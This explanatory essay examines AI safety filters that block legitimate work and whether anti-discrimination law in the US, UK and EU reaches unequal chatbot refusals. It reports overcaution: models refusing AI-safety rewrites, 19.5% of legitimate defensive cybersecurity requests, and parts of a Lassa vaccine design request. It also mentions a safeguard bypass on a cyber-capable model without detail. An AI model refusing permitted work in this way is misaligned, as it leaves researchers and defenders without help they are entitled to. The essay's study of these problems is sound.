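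*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an informal 2025 experiment that had found a similar effect in four older models. The models' task was to turn 100 harmful prompts into harmless ones of the same length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" raised refusals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse, but its rewrites were incomplete or poor, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. Anthropic had meant to slow down people who build frontier models. In these two cases the burden unintentionally fell on people trying to make models safe.

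### Defenders who sound like attackers

People who defend computer systems have a similar problem, because they have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These rates include vague answers that left out the useful details. All three models date from 2024.

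The models most often refused requests for help with system hardening, which means making a system harder to break into (43.8%), and with analysing malicious software (34.3%). They refused no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two sets equivalent in meaning, but they compared different requests, so the tasks may have differed as well as the words. They also found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusal much better than a list of such words did. The models seem to have reacted to a request's general resemblance to an attack, which a defender can't easily remove by rewording it.

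Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in the competition, and 11.6% of those that did not. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to leave out the authorisation, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. If they retried only the refused requests, as their description suggests, some of this fall would have happened anyway, because a chatbot's answer to the same request varies. Models refused 50% of requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but their other reported rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

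There was a reason to distrust people who said they were security researchers, since attackers make the same claim. But attackers can choose a model without such limits, whereas a bank's security team usually has to use the model its employer has approved. Anthropic has since relaxed its own cybersecurity filter. With Fable 5.1, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the rule now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits or to test a system by attacking it still go to an Opus model.

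### Vetting people and institutions

A developer can't tell from the chat whether a user is being honest, so it has to check who users are in some other way if it wants to let defenders and biologists through. Trusted access does this by replacing a rule about topics with a judgement about people and institutions. It could remove most of the burden from those who qualify, so the conditions for qualifying matter a great deal.

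In biology, OpenAI mainly assesses the applicant's institution. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that breaks the terms, and OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion. OpenAI also runs the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for select institutions that already have a service agreement, and applicants must ask their account representative for a form.

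A university hospital with a legal department can meet these conditions, but the virologist in Taiwan could not, because the university had no institutional account or budget for one. The virologist paid for a personal subscription instead. The user who started the thread argued that the scheme disadvantages researchers outside the major centres, for example in Brazil, where laboratories already have less equipment and software. An immunology student at an American university could not apply as an individual either, although the student's department paid for the account.

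Anthropic developed a life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by late August. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working to add partners in the US and abroad. Access was valuable because nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets in laboratory tests, where 10–15% is typical. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company had also used Mythos models for its own protein design research while its most capable model blocked such tasks for the public.

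Other support for scientists doesn't necessarily lift the filter. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions worldwide to laboratories led by someone at an academic or nonprofit research institution. At the time of the announcement, biologists and chemists in those laboratories could still use only Opus models.

Cybersecurity access schemes are more open to individuals. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program after enrolling in OpenAI's equivalent. A freelance security tester may therefore have a route to access that a freelance virologist lacks.

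There is a reasonable argument for relying on institutions in biology. A passport proves who someone is but not what they intend to do, whereas a university can supervise the work, investigate misconduct and lose its own access if a member misuses the model. OpenAI can also assess one hospital much more easily than its 400 scientists. But an affiliation is only indirect evidence of good intentions, as OpenAI acknowledges by asking about insider threats. The immunology student proposed checking individuals every year using background checks, university transcripts, grant numbers and published papers. That would help many people who can't apply now, and it might count as a less discriminatory alternative, but it would not help everyone equally. The student admitted that background checks are easy for US citizens and apologised to colleagues abroad.

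Trusted access can also create a gap between groups where there was none. Suppose a filter blocks every virologist in two countries. The developer then exempts those at approved institutions, who make up 80% of virologists in one country and 10% in the other. Fewer virologists are now blocked, and nobody is worse off in absolute terms. But 20% are still blocked in one country and 90% in the other, so a virologist's access now depends heavily on where they work.

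### One researcher's account of a Lassa vaccine

Lassa fever is a viral disease found in West Africa. After a recent resurgence in Nigeria, the government called on scientists to develop vaccines. One researcher who responded wanted to study the genes of the strains circulating there and choose viral fragments that a vaccine could use to train the immune system. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek helped with the design, and the researcher now plans to test the fragments by attaching them to phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

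This is one person's testimony, without the prompts or model versions, so it can't show that an American asking the same thing would have got more help. The likelier explanation is that scientists in Nigeria run into the filter more often, because they have more reason than most to ask about Lassa virus. The testimony also doesn't show that DeepSeek's answer was good, since the vaccine fragments have not been tested. But it is a plausible example of a double burden, in which scientists need to ask about a filtered topic because the disease is common in their region, and being based there makes it harder for them to get an exemption.

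The researcher also asks what the refusals achieved if another model answered the question. For this request, they may have achieved very little. A filter can still be worthwhile if the model that answers is less capable than the one that refuses, because an attacker who has to use the weaker model gets less help. The vaccine researcher also gets less help, so a developer has to weigh the two effects against each other.

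### The directive against foreign nationals

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted access to two AI models by nationality rather than by topic. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's noncitizen employees. Officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the same technique could draw similar abilities from other public models, such as GPT-5.5.

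Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and did not try to separate users by nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and DIGIT reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore access worldwide. Access was back by 3 July, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Unlike a topic filter, the directive named a group, but Americans and foreigners lost the same models for the same length of time because Anthropic could not check nationality. If it could have, a Canadian engineer in Seattle would have lost help with everything from spreadsheets to travel plans, while an American at the next desk kept it. Nationality is also a poor guide to who would exploit a bypass, since an American can use one just as easily as a foreigner.

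Companies may be better able to apply such a rule next time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It advises businesses to identify which users are foreign nationals, including staff who reach a restricted model only through an internal tool. A company with these records can exclude only foreign nationals and keep the service running for everyone else.

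### When an occupation carries a protected trait

Discrimination law does not protect people for being virologists or penetration testers. A filter on their work raises a discrimination issue when the occupation, the reason for asking or the conditions for an exemption are closely tied to a protected characteristic.

Nationality is the most likely case, because of the vetting. A limit to US organisations has nearly the same effect as a nationality rule, since most scientists at Nigerian universities are presumably Nigerian. The limit still depends on the institution rather than on citizenship, so a Nigerian scientist at a hospital in Boston could qualify and an American at a university in Lagos could not. A developer might answer that it can verify American institutions more reliably, or that its agreement with the US government leaves it no choice. Either reason might justify the difference,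 but both would become weaker the longer the limit lasted.

The link with ethnicity is usually weaker. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users are biologists, that an ethnic minority makes up 20% of the biologists and 6% of the other users, and that all users have the same number of sessions. If the filter interrupts half of biologists' sessions and 1% of everyone else's, it interrupts 2.6% of the minority's sessions and 1.4% of the majority's. The minority's rate is nearly twice as high, but about 97% of the minority are not biologists and would be interrupted no more often than other non-biologists. The burden would be more concentrated if one community both suffered from a disease and supplied most of the people who study it.

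Disability was the clearest concern at launch because, until the August update, chronically ill people who asked about their symptoms and lab results got answers from a weaker model. The people still affected are probably those whose questions resemble research, such as a parent who reads papers on how a faulty protein folds because their child has a rare genetic disease. In July, Anthropic (2026) invited researchers to apply for grants to study rare diseases, but a parent who reads papers at home is unlikely to apply.

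Nobody can tell from the published figures how large any of these burdens is. Anthropic's numbers (95% of sessions, 85% fewer fallbacks, 60% fewer interventions) are averages that don't separate users by country, employer or health. Forum complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, so nobody can calculate the missing rates from them. A developer could publish the number of applications to each trusted access scheme, the share it approved and the waiting time, by country and type of institution, without asking anyone about their ethnicity. Measuring the effect on disabled people would require a survey of volunteers who report their own health and let researchers count their fallbacks.

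## Does United States law reach an unequal refusal?

Suppose a chatbot keeps refusing questions about Lassa fever from a California nurse whose family comes from Nigeria, and an audit shows that it wrongly refuses Nigerian Americans about seven times as often as other users because they ask about a filtered topic more often. American law has had a test for this kind of gap since 1971. Her main problem would be finding a statute that applies the test to chatbots.

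### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Until 1965 the company openly kept Black workers at a North Carolina power station in its lowest-paid department. It then required a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests for better jobs. In the state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the change were doing the same jobs well without diplomas. The Supreme Court held that the company's intentions did not matter, because Duke Power could not show that its requirements were related to the work.

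In 1991 Congress wrote a version of this test into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

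Software may make the first step easier. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women suing over pay and promotion could not proceed as one class because thousands of managers had made separate decisions. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that an algorithm is the kind of single practice those women lacked, since it applies the same criteria to everyone and anyone with access can rerun it with altered inputs. Although a chatbot's individual answers vary, its overall pattern is stable enough to test. Kim and Eisler consider the law adequate and think claimants lose because they can't get the data.

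That is persuasive for a single filter, but a refusal can come from the model, a classifier, a blocklist or an account penalty, and the user can't tell which. Title VII lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. A developer could reply that the parts of its system can be separated, since it can switch off the classifier and leave the model running.

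At the second step, the developer would argue that its filter is meant to avoid helping someone make a biological weapon. Few judges would dismiss that aim, so the third step would probably decide the dispute. The nurse could cite Anthropic's August 2026 update to its biology filter as evidence that narrower filters are possible. But Anthropic adopted that alternative, and a developer loses at this step for refusing to adopt one. To show that a still narrower filter would stop attackers equally well, she would need to test it against attacks, which requires access that only the developer can give.

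### Did the filter cause the gap?

The Supreme Court tightened the first step in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). A Dallas charity argued that Texas was approving too much subsidised housing in mostly Black areas and too little in white suburbs. The Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it required "robust causality" so that defendants are not held liable for racial disparities they did not create. When the case went back to the trial court, the charity lost because it had not tied the pattern to a specific policy.

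A developer would say that it did not create Lassa fever or decide who asks about it. Appeals courts have disagreed about arguments of this kind:

- In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove that they were in the country legally. The rule was about ten times as likely to exclude Latinos as other people. The Fourth Circuit held that this was enough to show causation, although the landlord had no influence over anyone's immigration status.
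- In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), landlords near Dallas refused tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, most of whom were Black. The Fifth Circuit held that the charity had not shown that the landlords' policy, rather than the existing make-up of the area's voucher holders, caused the disparity.

The first decision would help the nurse, but the second would probably defeat her claim, because her evidence shows an exposure gap. *Griggs* supports the first. Duke Power's rule turned unequal schooling into unequal jobs, even though the company did not run North Carolina's segregated schools. A filter similarly turns an unequal need for information into unequal service. Evidence of a sensitivity gap would avoid the dispute, because a filter that blocks Fatima but answers Mary creates the disparity itself.

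### Federal laws on serving customers

None of this helps unless a statute covers the service. Title II of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in *public accommodations*, businesses that serve the public. It does not mention sex, and its list of businesses dates from 1964 and covers hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued AOL for letting other users abuse Muslims in its chat rooms. A federal judge held that a chat room is not a place of public accommodation, and a chatbot seems no more like a place.

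The Americans with Disabilities Act is more promising for someone with HIV whose questions are blocked by a virology filter. It restricts rules that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled customers, whatever the business intended. But courts disagree about whether it covers a business with no physical premises. In *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022), a California appeals court held that the act did not cover a shop that existed only as a website.

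Even a covered business may be free to decide what it sells. In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), an insurer capped lifetime benefits for AIDS at $25,000 under one policy and $100,000 under another, but allowed $1 million for other conditions. The Seventh Circuit held that the insurer had to sell its policies to people with AIDS but did not have to make the policies equally useful to them. Judge Posner compared the insurer to a camera shop, which must serve disabled customers but need not stock cameras designed for them. By that reasoning, a developer that gives people with HIV the same account as everyone else can have its model refuse virology questions.

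Section 1981, a law from 1866, gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts. It also covers ancestry and isn't limited to particular kinds of places, so a chatbot's terms of service could fall under it. But it prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) that the claimant must also show that the contract would have gone differently but for race.

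A paired test can help show that race made the difference, but it doesn't prove intent, because the developer may not have known that its classifier reacted to names. The nurse's evidence of an exposure gap doesn't prove that race made the difference or that the developer intended it.

Black and Hispanic video creators brought a section 1981 claim in *Newman v. Google*, filed in 2020. They alleged that YouTube's software restricted their videos because of their race, and cited videos by white creators that YouTube had not restricted. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the case in 2023 because the videos differed in too many other ways for the comparisons to plausibly point to race. A claimant with a chatbot audit would start with better evidence, because chatbot users can send the same prompt under two names thousands of times, while the creators could not upload the same video under two identities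 at scale.

### State and city laws

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act fits much better, at least on its face. It covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and its protected traits include ancestry, medical condition, sexual orientation, citizenship and primary language. Each violation carries at least $4,000 in damages. California courts have applied the act to online services. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), an appeals court let a claim proceed against the dating app for charging higher prices to users over 30.

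For most topic filters, however, the Unruh Act has the same gap as section 1981. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), a landlord accepted only tenants whose income was at least three times the rent, and two women on low incomes argued that this policy mainly affected women. The California Supreme Court held that the act requires intentional discrimination, so unequal effects are not enough. Disability is the exception, because a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act also violates the Unruh Act.

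The nurse would therefore probably lose in her own state. Someone affected by a region filter could have a better chance. If an engineer had deliberately raised the risk score for requests in Persian, a court could treat that as a rule about users' primary language. Citizenship is also on the list, although a federal order such as the June 2026 nationality directive would override state law.

New York City's Human Rights Law goes further, because it applies to providers of services as well as places and expressly allows disparate impact claims against them. A claimant who shows that a group of policies causes a disparity need not identify which one is responsible, so a user who doesn't know which layer of the system refused a request can still sue. The business then has to show that the policy is significantly related to a significant business objective. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted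 disparate impact rules that also cover public accommodations.

The city's human rights agency has applied this law to a content filter. In December 2018 the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content and used image-recognition software to find it. The software also flagged many harmless pictures, and LGBT users complained that the ban affected them most. The agency investigated, and in a 2022 settlement Tumblr agreed to improve its appeals process, train its moderators on these issues, review old cases and hire an expert to look for bias in its software.

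The Tumblr settlement is the closest American precedent for a challenge to a topic-level rule, but it has little legal weight. It binds only the parties, and no court decided whether the ban had a disparate impact or whether Tumblr had a defence. It does show what a regulator may ask for, and every listed remedy would work for a chatbot.

### When the filter sits inside a hiring tool

The law gives much stronger protection when a refusal affects a job, a home or a loan. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool that uses a chatbot model to summarise and rank applicants. The model's biology filter blocks the CV of an applicant who has worked on Lassa virus, the tool returns an error, and she drops out of the ranking. Title VII applies here because the same topic-level rule that denied the nurse an answer has kept this applicant from a job.

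*Mobley v. Workday* will largely decide whether such an applicant can sue the maker of the tool. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday was not his prospective employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his disparate impact claims proceed. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Workday could count as the employers' agent because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, so the suit could continue only because it had a statute that covers unequal effects.

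In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim, calling Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy". She has mostly ruled against the company since. In March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reports, she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, not only employees, from disparate impact. That summer, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she allowed claims under California law to continue because Workday has its headquarters there, and she refused to let the company appeal early to the Ninth Circuit. But she also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, which supports Kim and Eisler's point that the obstacle is access to information.

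On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the company argues that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also disputes that there is a single practice to challenge, since the three features came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only when an employer switches them on and configures them.

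On causation, Workday points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weak because most applications end that way at any employer, so the similarity doesn't show whether rejection was *more common* where the feature was on. The applicants also have a serious problem, because according to Workday the data they obtained do not include anyone's age. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

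Even if the applicants win, the developer of the underlying model would be harder to hold liable than the maker of the screening tool, because employers delegate screening to a firm like Workday, not to the developer of a general-purpose model several steps away whose biology filter happened to block a CV.

Housing law has a similar precedent in *Louis v. SafeRent*, where a federal court in Massachusetts let tenants sue a company whose scores left out the value of their housing vouchers. The company settled for about $2.3 million in 2024. A letting agent's chatbot that ended the conversation whenever an applicant mentioned domestic violence could raise the same kind of claim, because most of those applicants would be women. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to lenders, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact.

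### The federal retreat since April 2025

Federal agencies used to bring many of the cases that individuals could not afford to bring. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC backed Mobley early in his case and cited its own AI guidance, which it later deleted. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

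| Agency | Steps since the order | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Removed disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes (December 2025); issued a legal opinion against such liability under Title VII (June 2026) | For funded programmes, nobody |
| EEOC | Closed pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact (September 2025); planned to rescind parts of its hiring guidelines from January 2027 | Workers and applicants |
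| Office of Personnel Management | Dropped its references to those guidelines (July 2026) | Workers and applicants |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | Proposed deleting its disparate impact rule (January 2026) | Tenants and buyers |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Proposed a rule that the credit law does not cover disparate impact (November 2025) | Borrowers, if courts disagree with the bureau |
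| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Stopped examining banks for disparate impact (July 2025) | Borrowers, on the same condition |

The Justice Department's repeal of its disparate impact rules, in the first row, has the most complete effect. A university that receives federal money might give all its students the same filtered chatbot. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people, such as these students, cannot enforce the disparate impact rules for funded programmes. Only the government could enforce the Justice Department's rules, and the repeal removed that protection.

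Title VII is safer for now. Kim and Eisler note that the June 2026 opinion guides the executive branch and that a later administration can overrule it. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, so only Congress or the courts can remove it. The courts might do so. In 2009, Justice Scalia suggested that disparate impact rules may conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing employers to make decisions based on race. In the meantime, *Mobley* has continued without federal support. In her March 2026 ruling, Lin found the EEOC's long-standing view of the age discrimination law persuasive.

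### Colorado removes its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado came closer than any other state to a general law against discrimination by AI. An act passed in 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

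Colorado's new act contains no duty to prevent discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* confirms that the duty of reasonable care is gone, along with mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. A business that uses automated technology to materially influence a *consequential decision* must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days. It must also offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

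An ordinary chatbot refusal is almost certainly not a consequential decision, for several independent reasons:

- The act excludes technology that answers questions or generates content for consumers, provided that nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and that its usage policy forbids them. A developer can meet the second condition by adding a sentence to its terms.
- "Content moderation" is expressly not a consequential decision, and neither are activities relating to cybersecurity technology. The act does not define content moderation, but refusing a prompt because of its topic fits the ordinary meaning.
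- The decision must concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health-care services or essential government services. The nurse could argue that medical information is a health-care service. But a second Colorado law passed in 2026, the Chatbot Safety Act, forbids chatbots to present their output as equivalent to licensed professional services, which makes her argument harder.

A hospital's chatbot would also be largely exempt, because most of the act does not apply to health-care providers covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers.

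The applicant whose CV vanished from the ranking is in a much better position, because the act covers hiring and a tool that ranks candidates clearly influences it. She could still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the act makes clear that both the employer and the tool's developer can be liable, each according to its share of the fault. The act voids contracts that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to another. A developer is liable only if the employer used its technology as the developer intended, documented or marketed it, so the maker of a general-purpose model can again avoid liability by forbidding such uses. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties.

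The first version of the draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gave the example of a company that builds an application on someone else's language model and would have to pass on whatever documentation the model's developer provides. A business would also have to give specific reasons for an adverse decision, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be specific enough. If refusals were covered, a chatbot could no longer just tell a user that a request violates its usage policy.

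An October revision presumes that a system influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may independently reach the same result as the software. The objection has some merit, though the draft lets businesses rebut the presumption. For filters, the presumption may be too narrow. When a model refuses to process a CV, there may be no output to review, so the applicant would have to prove, without the presumption, that the model influenced the decision.

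At the public hearing on 26 October, consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act. They cover a similar list of decisions but apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement, so they are no more likely than Colorado's act to reach a chatbot's refusal.

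### xAI's suit against a law that no longer exists

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI claimed the act violated freedom of speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The speech claim bears directly on refusals. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law forced developers to build the state's preferred views into their systems.

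The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. It argued that the act itself compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The 2024 act had exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold. It gave xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. The 28 days could run from the replacement law, which the governor signed on 14 May, in which case the deadline passed in June. They could also run from the adoption of the rules that implement that law, in which case they have not started. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid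 Lawsuit*, described the case as continuing and enforcement as suspended in early October.

Much of xAI's complaint no longer applies, because the new act does not regulate what developers' systems produce. xAI could still object to the disclosure duties, but courts usually allow states to require businesses to state facts about their services. The case is therefore less likely than it was in April to produce a ruling on whether a state can require a chatbot to treat groups equally.

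### Is a refusal protected by section 230?

A claimant who finds a suitable statute still has to overcome section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its main provision stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that *someone else* provided. The section has exceptions, including for federal crimes and copyright, but none for civil rights. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a Sikh group sued under Title II after Facebook blocked its page in India. A federal judge in California dismissed the claim because section 230 protects decisions about what to publish.

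LGBT video creators faced the same defence in *Divino Group v. Google*, filed in 2019. They alleged that YouTube hid or stopped paying for videos because of words such as "gay" and "trans", which would be an example of the identity-word shortcut. The judge rejected their free speech claim because YouTube is a private company, and later treated section 230 as barring their claims that it had discriminated by restricting their videos. As a result, no court examined whether YouTube's software reacted to those words.

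Section 230 does not shield platforms from liability for everything their software does. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. A California appeals court let her sue under the Unruh Act because Facebook designed the targeting tools and its own algorithm helped choose who saw the adverts.

Chatbots have a weaker claim to protection than either platform. YouTube restricted videos that its creators had made, whereas the developer's own model writes a chatbot's answers and refusals. In a 2023 hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and so would not be protected. A developer might argue that it is declining to process the *user's* content, but the nurse is not asking anyone to publish her question.

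A second provision of section 230 may be more useful to developers. It protects good-faith action to restrict access to material that the provider considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", and does not expressly require that someone else wrote the material. This clearly covers a filter against pornography, but whether it covers a filter on virology depends on how broadly courts read "otherwise objectionable". In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the phrase does not cover blocking a rival's product to harm competition. A claimant could argue that ethnic discrimination is not good faith, but bad faith would be hard to prove when nobody intended the unequal refusals.

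### Is refusing an editorial choice?

The First Amendment would be the developer's other defence, and it has one close precedent. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York residents who campaigned for democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu under section 1981 and state civil rights law for leaving their writing out of its results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, ruling that choosing what to show is an editorial judgement, like a newspaper's, even when the results favour a government's position. The developer of a Chinese chatbot that refused to discuss Tiananmen Square could make the same argument.

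The Supreme Court strengthened this defence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it said that platforms engage in expression when they compile and moderate feeds according to their own standards. But it left open what happens when software only follows users' behaviour. Justice Barrett doubted whether a company makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI to remove "hateful" content and lets the AI decide what is hateful. Her doubt applies more strongly to a false refusal, because a developer can hardly claim to have expressed itself when its chatbot blocks a question that the developer's own policy allows.

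Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbots, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold that it was. Even if it is speech, a safety filter is not the kind of objection to a message that succeeded in *303 Creative*.

The strength of the editorial defence also depends on which gap the claimant has found. It is strongest against the nurse's exposure claim, because a developer that refuses to discuss Lassa virus with anyone has made a choice about content. The defence is weaker if the chatbot explains the virus to Mary but refuses Fatima, because the developer was willing to provide the content and the only difference is who would have received it. A newspaper's right to choose what it prints has never included a right to sell the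 paper only to white readers.

Using both defences together is awkward, because a developer has to argue that the content is somebody else's to get the main protection of section 230, but that the content is its own to get First Amendment protection. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her a dangerous challenge. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression under *Moody*, they can't also be information that someone else provided.

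## Does British or European Union law reach an unequal refusal?

In Britain, the nurse whose questions about Lassa fever a chatbot keeps refusing would have a statute that covers both online services and unintended effects, which she lacked in California. The *Equality Act 2010* forbids anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not", from discriminating against its users. Unlike the American law of 1964, it is not limited to a list of premises, so a free chatbot account should count.

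The *Equality Act 2010* also covers treatment that falls short of a refusal. Under section 31, failing to provide a service includes failing to provide it at the usual quality. If a chatbot gave Fatima a weaker answer than Mary, that would count whether or not Fatima knew. A silent downgrade that depends only on the topic is harder to challenge, because the developer could reply that the weaker model's answer is the usual quality for biology questions. The nurse would then rely on the Act's separate ban on subjecting users to "any other detriment". The Act also prohibits closing someone's account for a discriminatory reason, because that ends their service.

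Two exceptions could block a claim. Garden Court Chambers' *Services and Public Functions under the Equality Act 2010* notes that the rules on services don't cover age discrimination against people under 18, so a teenager could not use them to challenge the tighter limits for minors. The second exception, potentially much broader, is in Schedule 3, which exempts any "content service", a term from broadcasting law that includes supplying material for transmission over an electronic network. Read literally, that covers most of the internet, including a chatbot's answers. A court might confine the exception to broadcasters and online publishers, but its application to chatbots is untested.

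### Which groups EU law protects outside work

The European Union legislates on equality through directives, which require member states to pass matching national laws. A directive from 2000 bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in services available to the public, and one from 2004 does the same for sex. EU law requires protection for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. In 2008 the European Commission proposed closing this gap, but the change needs every member state's agreement.

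The nurse could therefore bring a claim anywhere in the EU, but a gay man would depend on national law if a filter blocked his questions about infections. German law protects him only in certain transactions, mainly those that a business conducts on similar terms with many customers, which probably include a chatbot subscription. Dutch law covers discrimination based on sexual orientation and religion in services more generally.

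France goes further by also protecting place of residence, economic vulnerability and the ability to speak a language other than French, all of which could matter for a filter that treats some languages or regions as risky. *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), from France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, describes a case against a French platform that pays people for small online tasks. The body found that the platform's recruitment discriminated by nationality, where applicants lived and where they had a bank account. The EU's race directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, whereas British law counts nationality as part of race.

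Unlike the race directive, the sex directive exempts the content of media and advertising, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are media content. Both directives use the EU's general definition of a service, which is something normally provided for payment. A free chatbot might still qualify, because the EU's court has accepted in other areas of law that the payment can come from advertisers.

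### Testing a block on sexual-health questions

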